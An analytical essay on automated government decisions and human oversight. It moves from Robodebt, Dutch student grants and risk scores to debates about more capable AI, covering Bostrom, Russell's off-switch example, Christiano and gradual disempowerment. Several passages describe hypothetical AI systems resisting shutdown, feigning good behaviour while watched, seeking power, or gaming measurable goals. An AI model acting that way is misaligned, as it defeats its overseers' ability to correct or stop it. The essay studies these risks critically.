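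Workers do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated to technicians that it had delivered nothing. Months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the public heard about the accidents. *How Humans Judge Machines*, a book on people's reactions to scenarios involving humans or machines, found that delegating work to AI tends to move responsibility up the chain of command. People may judge a written scenario more calmly than the first news reports of a disaster, when the person at the controls is the easiest to identify.

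In *The unaccountability machine*, the economist Dan Davies (2024) uses the term "accountability sinks" for arrangements that let everyone in an organisation avoid blame. Working Library's *Accountability sinks* illustrates the idea with a hotel company whose executive cuts the cleaning staff to save money. A guest later arrives to find that her room isn't ready. The clerk can offer her a voucher but not a room, and her complaint never reaches the executive.

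According to Davies, such an arrangement works only if it stops the experience of the people affected from changing how the system operates. Robodebt met this condition for years because officials applied each tribunal ruling only to the case at hand and kept averaging everyone else's income. HMRC changed its procedure for the British child benefit checks within months, so those checks met the condition only briefly.

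Davies's book also makes it harder to assign all the power to individuals. He draws on the management theorist Stafford Beer, who argued in the 1950s that organisations are a kind of artificial intelligence and can make decisions that differ from their members' intentions. In a New Books Network interview about the book, *The Unaccountability Machine*, Davies said that such a system is not conscious but has "consistent patterns of response to stimuli". If he is right, the whole organisation may be outside anyone's control, including its budgets, targets and forms as well as its software.

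### Rules that nobody is watching

Lazar makes an exception for learned systems beyond their owners' effective control, but most of the systems in the earlier cases do not fit this exception. However, he begins *Automatic Authorities* with the philosopher John Dewey's 1926 remark that an instrument can become a master "not because it has a will but because man has not". That remark would apply to simple tools too.

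*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) shows how power can pass gradually to the people behind a system. Officials who awarded Dutch student grants once knew many of the applicants and had great freedom in deciding how much to give them. One department head saw a student arrive by car and decided he could pay for his own education. Officials might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes.

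The agency began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. But a program can print a decision only if the decision falls into a standard category. Standard categories need standard assessments, which need standard forms, so automating each step pushed the agency to standardise the one before it. By the early 1980s, officials still had formal responsibility but in practice pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal. From 1986, clerks typed in the forms and the computer decided, and a person assessed the application only if the student objected.

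Speeding fines changed in the same way. A police officer could once let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign had been missing. From 1990, cameras recorded most offences, and a central agency's computers turned the data into fixed fines. The law no longer allowed a reduction for a missing sign. At first, the agency left its telephone number off the notices.

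Bovens and Zouridis conclude that discretion moved from front-line officials to the people who design the systems. Designers have to turn vague legal terms into exact instructions, and their interpretation then applies to everyone. A court later rejected their interpretation of the travel expense rules in the student grant software. Since designers are people, the shift in discretion largely supports the view that people hold the power. It also had real benefits, because decisions no longer depended on what an official happened to notice, such as who had come by car.

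The argument that nobody is directing the outcome is stronger when agencies link their systems. Suppose the grants office automatically gets its figures for parents' incomes from the tax authority. The tax authority changes its definition of income, and thousands of students lose part of their grants. The tax officials weren't thinking about students, and the grants office changed nothing. A minister could correct the mistake, but only after someone had noticed it and traced its cause.

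In *The Threat of Algocracy*, the philosopher John Danaher uses "algocracy" to mean government in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in decisions. He explicitly does not mean that computers seize control and serve their own interests. He worries that people will be unable to understand the reasons for public decisions, and that these decisions will then lack legitimacy even if they turn out well. Keeping an official involved may not help. For example, if software picks taxpayers to audit for reasons too complex for anyone to follow, the official who approves each audit has little basis for objecting.

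Danaher's argument raises a problem for Domingos's remedy, because better results from an algorithm strengthen the case for letting it decide, which leaves people less room to take part. The argument applies less well to very simple systems such as Robodebt, whose calculation anyone could have understood if the department had explained it.

American disability claims show how software can limit the reasoning of officials who still make the decisions. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) examines the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool, or eCAT, which examiners at the Social Security Administration must use for initial decisions. The regulations set out a five-step test for disability. The software takes examiners through it on a series of screens, determines which options they see at each step, and produces the written explanation that judges read if the claimant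 appeals.

The agency set up version 9.0 of the software so that examiners could not inadvertently base a decision on one particular rule, and it did so without amending the regulation. The change may well have prevented mistakes, and Talbert does not say how many claims it affected. He is concerned that a judge who reads the explanation can't tell whether the examiner considered a line of reasoning and rejected it or never had the option. The claimant can't challenge the omission because there is no record of it.

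Talbert's other example had a clearer effect. Immigration and Customs Enforcement changed its software for assessing detained immigrants so that it could no longer recommend release. By one study's estimate, this cut releases by half. Talbert argues that agencies should sometimes have to consult the public before making such changes, as they do for written rules. This would apply to software that staff must use, that rules out reasoning the law permits, and that shapes the record courts review.

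In both examples, officials chose the settings and could reverse them, so the software took power from examiners rather than from the agency. It also made the agency's choices harder for courts and the public to see. If senior officials later forget why a screen lacks an option, they may still be able to restore it but have no reason to think they should.

### Does a human in the loop help?

Legislators usually respond to these worries by requiring a person to review or approve automated decisions. Green surveyed 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms, including laws, bills, official guidance and papers about two controversial kinds of risk assessment. He sorted them by what they mainly ask for:

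| Main demand | Documents | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on "solely" automated decisions | 20 | An agency can avoid the limits by having someone sign |
| Human discretion | 14 | People often override the algorithm in the wrong cases |
| "Meaningful" human involvement | 7 | No document defines it precisely, and explanations can make people trust bad advice |

Green thinks such policies can do harm by making a poor algorithm seem safe to use. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS risk scores in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because a score can only improve sentencing if it changes some sentences.

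To test whether professionals notice bad advice, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with the help of AI recommendations. Some received advice from a discriminatory system and others from one designed to be fair. Participants followed the advice in 55 per cent of cases, whether or not it was biased. The fair system reduced gender bias in the decisions but did not eliminate it, according to a summary by the European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025). In interviews, participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

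These professionals were not rubber-stamping the advice, since they departed from it almost half the time, but they departed from it no more often when it was discriminatory. Suppose a program gets 80 out of 100 yes-or-no decisions right, and a reviewer reverses 45 per cent of them without being able to tell which are wrong. She corrects 9 of the 20 mistakes but also reverses 36 of the 80 correct decisions, so the number of correct decisions falls from 80 to 53. A regulator who only counted overrides might still think she was reviewing the decisions well.

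Other studies have found that people trust machines too much. According to Green, London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which Green and Yiling Chen gave people pretrial case files with or without a risk score. It reports that the score didn't make their decisions more accurate and, in some conditions, widened racial disparities. Green's own summary of his work with Chen is a little more favourable. He writes that advice from algorithms can improve people's predictions, but that people are usually wrong about when to depart from it.

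An algorithm can also change what people pay attention to. In simulated cases, judges, law students and members of the public gave a defendant's risk more weight relative to other considerations when they saw a risk score. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that a system can affect an official's judgment in this way while the official keeps full formal authority. It adds that even good judgment by the official isn't enough if the person affected has no way to question the decision.

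Green's conclusion that people cannot reliably oversee algorithms is probably too broad. Real judges often override risk scores, though usually badly, and Green himself cites a study in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County caught many of an algorithm's errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that automation bias persists with newer AI tools, but its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for their decisions.

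Oversight works better when checking an answer is much easier than producing one. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research showing that explanations reduce overreliance in those conditions but can increase it in others. Staff could check a match against HMRC's payroll records, but a caseworker who sees only a fraud score of 0.7 has nothing to compare it with.

It also helps to have people make their own decision before they see the machine's, but this has limits. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a review of the literature, reports that when an AI repeated a pathologist's own mistaken estimate of how much of a sample was tumour, it reinforced the mistake. The review also reports that non-specialists are especially likely to accept wrong advice, though trained doctors sometimes accept it too. An organisation that hires less experienced staff because it has bought a capable tool may therefore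 be removing the people best able to check it.

Green would move the main safeguard from front-line staff to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing, show evidence that staff can oversee it, and win public approval. Amsterdam's pilot did part of this by testing Smart Check against targets set in advance. The proposal is weak because it depends on an honest justification, and the officials behind Robodebt left averaging out of theirs. But it at least puts the burden on people with the authority to say no.

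### Systems that do not work

A more basic complaint is that many of these systems don't do what their sellers promise. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, started with a database of more than 800 incidents and controversies. They selected 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which a technology that claimed to use AI or data had failed and caused harm. They divided the failures into four groups:

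- Impossible tasks. No model can read criminality from a face, because there is no real connection to learn.
- Engineering failures. Idaho's formula for disability assistance relied on records so faulty that its developers had to discard two-thirds of them.
- Failures after deployment. Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of one year's facial recognition searches.
- False or misleading claims. A start-up called ScaleFactor sold automated bookkeeping that human accountants mostly did by hand.

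The researchers looked only for failures, so their collection can't show how common failure is, but it does show that a system can have great power over people even when it doesn't work. Michigan's MIDAS software wrongly flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment fraud. One of them, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy because the state acted on the false accusation, and it took the state two years to clear him.

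Idaho comes even closer to what Domingos described. People whose assistance had suddenly fallen could appeal, but the officials who reviewed the appeals would not question the formula, even though it was crude and wrong. One typical response was that it was "beyond my authority and my expertise".

Raji and colleagues therefore support Domingos's complaint that the machines are too stupid, but they give only limited support to his remedy of making them smarter. More capable AI could have found the corrupt records in Idaho or rejected the bad photographs in Las Vegas. But a careful statistician could also have found the Idaho records, so the state mainly needed someone to check them. No AI, however capable, could tell from a face whether someone had committed a crime. In Indiana, the governor insisted on keeping an automated welfare system that had increased denials by 54 per cent. A better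 program might have made fewer mistakes, but the governor already had reason to stop using the bad one.

The researchers also warn critics against believing companies' sales claims about their systems. Many people feared that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica could control voters, but its personality scores turned out to be "barely better than chance". The same caution applies to Domingos, because a system's owners and opponents can both be wrong about whether it holds power over people.

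### What remains of each view

The people behind these systems remain responsible for them. In the cases so far, people chose the goals, and no program stopped its owners from changing it. Better software would not have removed the contractors' share of savings in WISeR or the pressure on officials to deliver the savings promised from Robodebt. Chowdhury is right that saying "the computer did it" makes people's choices harder to challenge.

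The claim that someone behind the system always has effective control is less convincing. Designers may know how the rules work without seeing what happens to the people affected, and a minister may have authority over the rules and their effects without knowing about either. This can continue for years in an organisation even if none of its software is intelligent.

Domingos's claim therefore holds in a limited sense, because simple programs can bind an institution's staff while its leaders pay no attention. But much of the power that the staff lost has gone to designers, managers and suppliers, and none to the programs. The people affected may never learn who now holds it.

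## The argument that the greater risk lies in more capable AI

No program in the earlier cases acted to prevent its own shutdown. The Australian government ended Robodebt's averaging with an announcement, and Amsterdam dropped Smart Check after one unsuccessful pilot. Some researchers therefore think such systems are less dangerous than AI capable enough to resist correction. Domingos's remedy of smarter machines could bring that danger closer.

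### A capable machine with the wrong goal

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a machine could be far more intelligent than any person and still have almost any goal, even one as pointless as making paper clips. Whatever the goal, the machine would be more likely to reach it if it kept running, kept the same goal and obtained more money and computing power, so it would have a reason to seek these things although nobody had programmed it to. If it understood that its makers would shut it down for misbehaving, it might behave well until they could no longer shut it down.

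In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell blames the risk from more capable AI on the standard way of building it, in which people set an objective and the machine pursues it as effectively as it can. People rarely manage to write down everything they care about, and a more capable machine finds more ways to reach the objective at the expense of whatever they left out. Russell's example is a robot told to fetch coffee. Even without fearing death, it could disable its off switch if it worked out that it can't fetch coffee once someone has switched it off.

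Russell wants machines to be uncertain about what people want. Suppose a machine gives a plan a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 to people and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10 (invented numbers). If it goes ahead, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it leaves the decision to a person who knows whether the plan is good, the person allows a good plan and stops a bad one, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The machine therefore does best by leaving its off switch working and letting the person decide. A machine that was certain the plan was worth +10 would gain nothing by waiting for that decision.

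The calculation assumes that the person who can switch the system off knows when to do so and wants to. The officials behind Robodebt had the information they needed to make that decision, but they carried on. Their software could not have hidden its mistakes, because it contained no information about the people who ran it. Officials hid those mistakes instead. A capable system with the wrong goal might hide its own mistakes, even from officials who were looking for them.

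On this view, present harms differ in kind from those a more capable AI could cause, because people notice them and can reverse them. Policies can be reversed more fully than the harm to their victims, since some people died before Australia refunded the Robodebt debts. Still, the government could end the scheme whenever it chose. People could not count on being able to stop an AI that was better than its overseers at achieving its goals.

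*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) identifies three claims that the argument for catastrophe needs: that power is useful for so many goals that capable agents seek it by default, that developers cannot reliably remove this tendency before release, and that a superhuman agent that values power would be catastrophic for humanity. Some sceptics find too little support for the first claim, at least in a version strong enough to support the rest of the argument. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales adds that people would lose power in the most radical ways only if AI gained an extreme amount of it. He thinks the case for expecting AI to gain that much power is speculative.

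### Whether capability brings power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on the critique of predictive optimization, think the debate should focus on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, rather than on intelligence. They argue in their 2025 essay AI as Normal Technology and a later guide to it that benefits and risks arise when organisations deploy AI, not when developers build it, which gives people many chances to intervene. They add that many of the limits on a system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design.

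The earlier cases fit this well. Robodebt's software could do little more than divide by 26, but it affected hundreds of thousands of people because the department acted on its results. A highly capable model could not have stopped any benefits without access to the payment system. But Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can control an AI without first giving it the right goals, and that this doesn't seem particularly hard. Success in controlling simple software is poor evidence for that claim.

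The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, takes the opposite view. It published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over the work of AI research and soon becomes far more capable than people. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the group replies that Narayanan and Kapoor look only at the most cautious institutions. A hospital may spend months deciding whether to buy a tool for predicting sepsis, while its doctors start using ChatGPT without asking anyone. The group cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and a survey in which 51 per cent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week.

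Narayanan and Kapoor describe the same profession very differently. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 per cent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent in 2023. The two figures may come from different questions to different doctors, and both are old by late 2026. Neither measures how often the chatbot changed a treatment. But the AI Futures Project has a good point that an institution can let a machine shape its decisions without ever agreeing to it.

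The group also expects a superintelligent system to overcome outside limits by influencing the bureaucracies that impose them. This is the main point on which Narayanan and Kapoor disagree. They predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are wrong, an outside limit will hold only if the officials who enforce it can resist AI's persuasion. They acknowledge that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. AI already does a growing share of the leading companies' research. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, makes the simpler objection that gradual early effects do not prove that AI will resemble earlier technologies later on.

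In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by members of both camps. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and cheaper, and that if anyone deployed such a system within the next decade, the result would not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this will happen, because they think a system could become that capable only through long practice in the real world.

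Both camps also want to keep current AI from autonomously controlling critical systems, which they say include government decision-making. Simple software has had that kind of control since at least the 1980s, when it began deciding Dutch student grants. The statement's reason for caution is that nobody can yet be sure a model's goals match its users' goals. That hardly applies to a formula, but someone needs to notice bad results from either kind of system.

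### Harm now and harm later

Other critics object to giving priority to catastrophe. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper, examines a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors considered fear of extinction unconstructive and wanted serious discussion of actual risks. Two separate complaints underlie this view. One is that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, and the other is that certain harm should count for more than speculative harm.

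In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the first complaint in three survey experiments with 10,800 people. They randomly assigned participants to read five news headlines with short opening texts about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read none. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in style.

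All participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely the outcomes were, or how large the impact would be, depending on the study. The table shows how the headlines about existential risk affected ratings of immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses:

| Study, all in 2024 | Participants | Effect on ratings of immediate harms |
|---|---|---|
| February | 3,000 Americans | Capability up 0.18 on a scale from 1 to 5 |
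| May | 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons | Impact down 0.42 and likelihood up 0.36 on scales from 1 to 10 |
| June | 4,800 Americans | No clear change in impact or likelihood |

The fall in perceived impact in May is the only real sign of distraction. It narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested, and it did not recur in the larger June study. The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, but participants in every group still considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

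This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make ordinary readers stop caring about biased software. It is weaker evidence about the people who control budgets. A reader can worry about extinction and biased software at once, but a research funder that spends a million dollars on preventing extinction can't spend the same million on auditing welfare systems. Five headlines also can't reproduce the effect of years of news coverage.

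A well-known answer to the complaint about certainty is that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. *Big bang, low bar* takes its title from this argument. Suppose one policy is certain to harm 500,000 people, while an AI catastrophe would harm eight billion. If the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, the expected number of people harmed is eight million, and the catastrophe seems more urgent. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected number is 80,000, and the policy comes first, at least if every harm counts equally.

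No record of past catastrophes can show which of the two probabilities in the example is right. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the probability that human-level AI could lead to outcomes such as extinction at 5 per cent. That is far above both figures in the example, but it measures opinion. A government also needs to know how much it can reduce a harm, as well as how large the harm is. HMRC could protect thousands of families by moving a payroll check to the start of its procedure, but nobody can say how much an extra year of research would reduce the chance of a catastrophe. The critics therefore have a stronger case about where effort is sure to do good than about which danger is greater.

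### Systems that act with growing independence

A wide range of software lies between a formula that applies fixed steps and a superintelligence that escapes its makers. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, describe this range by four characteristics that increase a system's agency, especially in combination. By agency they do not mean consciousness or moral responsibility. A factory robot may run for weeks without an operator and still have little agency in their sense, because it only does what its program specifies.

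The table applies the four characteristics to Robodebt and to an imaginary AI agent instructed to reduce benefit overpayments. An AI agent is a program that plans and carries out tasks on its own.

| Characteristic | Robodebt's software | Agent with orders to reduce overpayments |
|---|---|---|
| Finds its own way to reach a goal | No, officials specified every step | Yes |
| Acts without a person in between | Yes, during the online phase | Yes, if it can send letters and change payments |
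| Behaves as if pursuing a measurable objective | Hardly, it applied a formula | Yes, the total overpaid |
| Makes decisions that build on each other over time | No | Yes, it can try one letter and adjust the next |

The agent might reduce overpayments by asking employers for exact pay records. It might also discover that people abandon their claims when a letter is long and the deadline short. In Robodebt, officials had to think of income averaging themselves, and investigators could later find out who had approved it. If the agent chose the method, investigators might find only a general instruction that sounded reasonable.

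Chan and colleagues chose the word "agency" partly to challenge the belief that developers fully control what their systems do. They still hold people responsible, and compare a company that is responsible for an agent it doesn't control to an employer who is liable for negligent hiring when an employee hurts someone.

They also warn about harms that are slow and spread across many people. Their example, which requires very little agency, is a single rent-setting algorithm that may have contributed significantly to higher housing costs across the United States. Each tenant would have seen only one rent increase at a time. Software that plans over long periods can also raise its own score by changing people's preferences instead of serving the ones they have. Few such systems were in wide public use when the paper appeared, but businesses now use AI agents for ordinary work, so the difference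 from older automated decisions now matters in practice.

### Losing control without a takeover

Two accounts combine the worry about capable AI with the kind of failure in the earlier cases. The first is *What failure looks like* (2019), a post by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. He begins by observing that machine learning is good at improving whatever people can measure. It is easier to reduce reported crime than to make people safer, and easier to persuade someone than to help her find out what is true. He argues that as AI improves, the gap will widen between how well it achieves measurable goals and how well it achieves the real ones.

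This is the problem of proxies across a whole society. A single organisation can correct a bad measure if someone outside it sees the damage, as tribunals, journalists and auditors did in several of the cases. Christiano expects this to get harder, because regulators and newspapers will also rely on AI that optimises for what they can measure. He expects people to feel that things are going wrong but to be unable to say where or to change much.

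Christiano then describes a second, more abrupt failure. Training rewards systems that perform well, and a system that seeks influence for its own ends has a reason to perform well while people are watching it. Some such systems might therefore spread through the economy unnoticed. During a war or another crisis, many could fail or turn against their users at once, and people might not recover control. Unlike the first failure, this one depends on Bostrom's claim that capable systems seek power. The failures in the earlier cases also make the first failure easier to believe.

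The second account does without power-seeking machines altogether. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their institutions even if AI improved only step by step and no system ever rebelled. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will.
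2. People keep them that way partly by deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI earns those rewards more efficiently.
5. The damage spreads, because a company that gains economic power can use it to change laws and public opinion.
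6. People become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps permanently, and in the end may not be able to meet their basic needs.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Businesses therefore need people both to make things and to buy them. A state funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a similar reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. That reason would weaken, regardless of the state's constitution, if its funding came mainly from taxes on AI companies' profits.

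People might not notice that they are losing power, because they could be getting richer. In what Kulveit and colleagues call "relative disempowerment", people live comfortably on investments or state payments while AI makes a growing share of the economy's decisions. In the worse case, "absolute disempowerment", AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and necessities become unaffordable even as the economy booms. A company that refused to hand decisions to AI would not prevent any of this if its competitors could work faster and more cheaply without human oversight.

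Small versions of the third step have already happened. For example, computers took over most decisions about Dutch student grants. Amsterdam was able to go back to manual screening because it still employed caseworkers, but a city that had dismissed its caseworkers would have found this much harder.

The sixth step is the weakest. Even if the economy stopped needing human work, people would lose control only if their votes, courts and property rights also stopped having any effect. Pensioners no longer work, but they can still vote against politicians who want to cut their pensions. The comparison is imperfect, since pensioners live in countries that still depend on younger people's labour. The fifth step is meant to address this by explaining how economic power could wear down political power. It gives a plausible reason to expect people to lose some influence, but not to expect the loss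 to be complete or permanent, and Bales would again ask for evidence that AI will become powerful enough.

The timing is also uncertain. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while firms and governments still needed people for a substantial part of their work, the third step would stop partway and people would keep much of their leverage. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Giving each AI system the right goals would not be enough, because the pressure comes from competition between the institutions that use them.

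### Capable models and simple formulas in 2026

Domingos wrote in 2018 that AI systems lacked common sense and would remain narrow specialists for the foreseeable future. That no longer describes the strongest models. Current models can already write software, analyse a contract and explain a tax rule, so it is wrong to criticise them as "too stupid". Both camps in the joint statement thought AI might match experts by 2027 or 2028 on a range of tests, including ARC-AGI-3, which measures reasoning in unfamiliar situations.

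More capable models can still be unreliable. The joint statement warns that a model may do a task well on average and yet, in its worst cases, fail in ways that no person would. In an office that handles a million claims, a model that makes a bizarre mistake in one claim out of 10,000 would affect 100 people, and staff who had grown used to its good work might not catch the mistakes.

Many of the systems that decide about benefits and credit have hardly changed. SCHUFA's new score adds up points for 12 criteria, and Australia's aged care tool combines rules with regression equations. In a passage that the AI Futures Project quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor report that most of the roughly 50 predictive systems they had collected used decades-old statistical methods, and that none used transformers, the design behind language models. They attribute this mainly to safety, because complex models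 are harder to test. The AI Futures Project thinks these systems have just not kept up with the technology. Either way, the most intelligent software and the software with the most formal authority over people are still largely different programs, and Domingos's sentence describes the second group better than the first.

Domingos keeps to his remedy in his 2025 paper on tensor logic, where he treats the faults of AI as an engineering problem. He argues for combining the learning ability of neural networks with the reliability and transparency of logical reasoning. For a benefits office, the transparency may matter more than the added ability, because it would help claimants find mistakes, as SCHUFA's simpler score helps consumers do.

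Language models are harder to check than Robodebt was. Anyone who knew Robodebt's method could reproduce its average with a calculator, but nobody can reproduce a language model's answer that way. The reasons a model gives for a refusal may sound convincing without being what produced the answer. Staff can also use a language model without their employer buying anything. If a caseworker pastes a claimant's letter into a chatbot and follows its advice, the file may show only the caseworker's decision, and a tribunal would not know there was chatbot advice to examine.

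More capable AI could also bring real gains. A language model can read a student's letter explaining that she only worked in the summer, a detail that no field on Robodebt's form could have captured. It could detect that an employer's figure covers a whole year and request the payslips. It could do this for every claimant at once, in any common language, and so make up for some of the staff time that agencies have cut.

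The American food stamp programme, SNAP, shows the pressures agencies will face when making these choices. Marketplace reported on 30 November 2026 that states were spending millions of dollars on untested AI systems to scan applications for possible mistakes before benefits go out. Under the Trump administration's stricter rules, states face financial penalties if they make too many payment errors. Marketplace describes the software only as AI, so some of it may be simpler than a language model.

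Such penalties give states a good reason to check applications, but they also create the gap Christiano describes between what people can measure and what they want. A family that gives up after a mistaken question about its income receives no payment, so it can't add to the payment errors. A capable model could tell that family exactly which payslip is missing, but it could also find something to question in almost any application. A state that counts only its payment errors couldn't tell whether the system was helping eligible families or driving them away.
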